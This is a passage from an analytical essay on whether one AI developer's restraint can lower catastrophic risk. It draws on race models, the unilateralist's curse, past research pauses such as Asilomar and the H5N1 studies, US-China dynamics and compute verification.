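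The model can also show what a single developer achieves by holding back. One of the five hostile teams that know nobody's capability could either quit or keep competing without cutting safety at all. Armstrong and colleagues don't work through these options, but their assumptions lead to these chances of disaster.

| What one of the five teams does | If the others keep cutting safety as before | If the others adjust |
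|---|---|---|
| Competes like the rest | 60% | 60% |
| Competes but never cuts safety | 58% | 50% |
| Quits | 60% | 50% |

If the other teams don't react, one team's restraint barely reduces the risk, which is close to what developers claim. If they do react, it lowers the risk by about ten percentage points, because they have less reason to cut corners. Quitting works about as well as competing safely, since a team that never cuts safety wins less than 5 per cent of the time.

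*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. An announcement that the firm can quietly reverse wouldn't have this effect.

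The model also explains why firms might race towards something they expect to be bad for them. Suppose that AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would cost every firm 200, and that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Winning is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 on average, and losing is worth −80. If nobody builds AGI, everyone gets zero. Each firm would rather win than lose, so it races if it expects the others to, even though they would all be better off if nobody did. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms face this situation once the number of firms in the market exceeds a critical level.

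Above the critical number of firms, giving each firm more resources raises the risk that AGI will be catastrophic once somebody achieves it. Below that number, more resources lower the risk, because firms spend some of them on safety. A government that rationed chips could therefore make a small, cautious industry more dangerous. Nobody has measured the critical number for AI, or how strongly real companies respond to one another's caution, so these models show only that restraint can spread.

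### One optimist is enough

Competition isn't the only reason why a dangerous technology may go ahead against most developers' judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone, but who each have the power to act alone and sometimes misjudge the consequences. If the action would do more harm than good, it takes only one mistaken optimist for it to happen. When each of N developers has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a release to be safe, the chance that at least one releases is

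P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to develop a technology, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With 20 developers it is 88 per cent. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

The formula also shows how much one developer's restraint reduces the risk. If one of the five withdraws for good, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 41 per cent to 34 per cent. If one of the 20 withdraws, it falls by only about one percentage point. A single developer's restraint lowers the risk as long as the others might also refrain, but by much less when there are many developers.

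Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers can share their data and reasoning, unless sharing is itself the dangerous act, and they can require a margin of safety before acting. In one example, the typical error in estimating the net benefit is 1. A developer on its own should proceed if its estimate is above zero. With two developers, each should proceed only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. A developer that finds itself alone in wanting to proceed should treat the others' reluctance as evidence that it has made a mistake.

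A simpler option is for the five developers to vote and follow the majority. A wrongful release then requires at least three of them to be wrong, and the chance of that is under 1 per cent if their errors are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed safety test, they will probably be wrong together and a vote won't help. A vote among developers also excludes the other people affected by the decision and organisations that could have built the technology but chose not to. Bostrom and colleagues doubt whether a country should have a vote if it intends to proceed whatever the result.

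Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If a good treaty needs five signatures and each government has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails 41 per cent of the time.

One objection is that many advances came from people who defied their colleagues. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone actors who turned out to be right better than those who did damage, such as the landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. They also accept that defiance may have done more good than harm in periods when most people were too deferential. The objection is weaker for an irreversible step that could be catastrophic, because later generations can't correct it.

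### Whether the careful developer should lead

A careful leader could use its head start to make its system safe before rivals finish theirs. In the race model, when everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With five hostile teams and a μ of 2, the average lead is one third, so the leader typically takes only a third of full precautions. Halving the enmity would double the leader's safety for the same lead. A developer that wants to lead for the sake of safety therefore has a reason to reduce hostility, though this is hard to do while trying to beat its rivals.

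Leads in AI are short. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor and former governor of India's central bank, observes in Mint that the best AI model regularly comes from a different company. He expects even a firm with a self-improving model to gain only a month or two before others follow. He also suspects that the heads of the top laboratories don't trust one another with such power, and that each believes only he can handle it well. If he is right, each of them can claim to be the careful developer who should lead, so that claim is no basis for choosing among them.

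The atomic bomb is the best-documented test of this claim. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he came to think he had overestimated the German threat. Many of his fellow scientists had also cited that threat as their reason for joining, but they kept working after Germany's defeat.

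The scientists who argued that somebody else would build the bomb feared Germany, which never came close. Their argument did hold for the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949 with help from spies, though Bostrom thinks it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. But Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority only after Hiroshima, so the American lead helped create the Soviet competition that later seemed to justify it.

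### What happened when biologists stopped

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone some kinds of research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that the altered organisms might spread disease. The pause held for about seven months, until participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed on safety guidelines under which most of the work could resume. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules the following year and later relaxed them as the feared harms did not appear.

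This pause was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and the people asking for the pause were leaders of the field. They also expected to be back at work within months. Hardly anyone stood to lose money, since Genentech, the first major company in the field, was founded only in 1976. The episode shows that scientists can stop for long enough to agree on precautions, but it offers little evidence about whether they can give up a technology, because nobody tried to.

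The bird flu studies were harder to restrict. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December a US advisory board asked the journals to leave key details out of the two teams' papers. In January 2012 about 40 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to a year. As far as anyone knows, they kept to it. But the board reversed its advice on revised versions of the papers, and both appeared in full by June 2012.

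In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding research that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten of them. It lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case reviews. The pause held because researchers needed the money, but it applied only to US government funding, so work funded by other sources could legally continue.

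The dispute continued after the reviews. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to US funding for dangerous research of this kind in countries such as China and Iran. He also paused funding for it elsewhere until officials had written a new policy, due within 120 days. In the same order, he asked for a plan to deal with research that the government doesn't fund, which the 2014 pause didn't cover.

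Biologists working on mirror life tried to stop much earlier. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that people's immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could also spread among animals and plants. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

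Nobody is known to have broken with this position, but the 38 scientists thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody could have done it yet. Restraint has also required little sacrifice, because companies have no products that depend on mirror bacteria and the scientists didn't object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Restraint will be tested more seriously if the organisms become easy to make or valuable to own. Acting early avoided the problem Collingridge described, in which people discover a danger only after they have come to depend on the technology.

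### The cases people remember

These episodes are a selected sample. People remember Asilomar because prominent scientists met there and the pause worked. Attempts at restraint that collapsed within a week left few records, which makes restraint look more reliable than it is. Ideas that researchers quietly dropped because they seemed too dangerous also left few records, so restraint looks rarer than it is. Even if three successful pauses were a random sample of attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

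The sample can also include failures that nobody has noticed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a vast programme to make them, which Russia admitted only in 1992. For most of that time, an outside observer might have counted the treaty as a success.

Other attempts at restraint failed publicly. Only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works in the late 1970s, and all of them kept it secret, but the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, despite wide agreement among scientists that nobody should try this yet. Both cases fit the unilateralist's curse, since most of those able to act had refrained. A Chinese court later jailed He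 for three years, which may deter others but can't undo what he did.

### How AI compares

Few organisations can train a frontier model, so restraint is easier to agree on than in embryo editing, which many more people might one day be able to do. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Restraint still requires the companies to trust one another, and each has many employees who could leave with what they know.

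The money involved makes restraint harder. Berg's colleagues lost a few months of experiments, whereas AI companies have committed enormous sums to computing power. Rajan points out that this spending puts them under pressure to show more revenue quickly. He thinks their dependence on computing power could also slow them down, because many American politicians want to pause approvals of new data centres. If a pause made computing power scarce, investors would want more of it to go to paying customers and less to new models. Such a slowdown wouldn't require any company to act against its own interests.

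Computing power is also easier to observe than a biology experiment. Gan cites research finding that outsiders can detect large concentrations of it, monitor how companies use it, and distinguish training models from serving customers. To verify a complete pause, inspectors would need to confirm that nobody was using the chips to train or improve models, whereas to verify a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe, they would have to assess the danger itself. A pause may therefore be easier to verify than a more flexible rule, even though companies would find it harder to accept.

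A leading developer's restraint has less effect if other developers publish equally capable models soon afterwards. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Rajan says that Chinese models, many of which have open weights, have consistently stayed a few months behind the leading American ones. On these figures, OpenAI may be giving people who defend computer systems a head start of only months by restricting Astra's hacking functions to them.

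The followers' present lag doesn't show how fast they would move if the leaders stopped, because they learn from the leaders' methods and products. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted, which suggests that the halt would slow the rival too. If the same is true of open-weight developers, a pause at the frontier would delay dangerous public models by longer than the present lag, though those models would still arrive unless the followers also stopped.

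### The argument about China

American opponents of a slowdown often say that if the United States doesn't build superintelligence, China will. RAND, a research institute, modelled the choice countries face between accelerating and holding back. It concluded that incentives will probably continue to favour acceleration, though it acknowledged that the model is a simplification. The result depends on how governments perceive the technology's risks and the benefits of developing it first, and these perceptions can change. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the two countries are not in a race, and that a race would not be worth running.

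Rajan thinks the competition is manageable. American laboratories would continue some development under the slowdown he has in mind, and he considers it unlikely that anyone will gain a permanent advantage. He also says Chinese leaders worry about AI and might slow down if they saw the United States doing so. In the race models, the value of restraint depends on this response, but Rajan bases his claim on a judgement about Chinese attitudes, not on an observed reaction to an American pause.

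In June 2026 Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. In September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. Beijing's statement called the latter the China-US AI dialogue. The governments planned a further exchange by November. The reporting channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit either side's training runs. It helps restraint mainly by getting officials to exchange information, which gives them a starting point if they later want to negotiate limits.

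Common Dreams reports that in a November post, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is bound to come and that the only question is how to build it safely. He also wrote that superintelligence is arriving, and that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

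Wang's statement still matters because believing that a technology is inevitable can help make it so. Each company races partly because it expects the others to, so a leading competitor that publicly doubts the technology is inevitable gives the others a reason to reconsider. But Meta gave up nothing by expressing doubt, and a rival that slowed down in response would be taking a large risk based on a social media post.

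### Observations that would show restraint can hold

The most informative evidence would be how rivals respond when a leading developer puts itself at a disadvantage by pausing. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next main training run by six weeks is one chance to observe this, though the delay is short and other companies have their own reasons to slow down or speed up. The claim that one developer's restraint is futile would look much weaker if competitors that had planned large training runs also delayed them and gave Anthropic's pause as a reason, and stronger if they used the time to overtake Anthropic.

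A company's promise to hold back would be tested harder if a competitor released a clearly better model and the company still had to wait until it met its own safety conditions. Keeping the promise while all the companies are at a similar stage proves little. Anthropic removed its earlier pledge before it faced the harder test.

Governments could test inspections before relying on them. Two countries might agree to each hide a few harmless training runs and see whether the other's inspectors find them. If the inspectors found nearly all of them, each government would have reason to believe that the other was keeping a future agreement. If they missed half, a promise to stop would rest mainly on trust, as the biological weapons treaty did.

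If a capable developer withholds a model's weights because it found a dangerous ability in the model, and no other developer releases the weights of an equivalent model within a few months, that would be evidence that holding back can change the outcome. One such case could be luck. Several cases, including some in China, would suggest that developers had come to share a norm of restraint, as flu researchers did for a year in 2012, even though a developer, unlike a flu researcher, could get very rich by breaking it.
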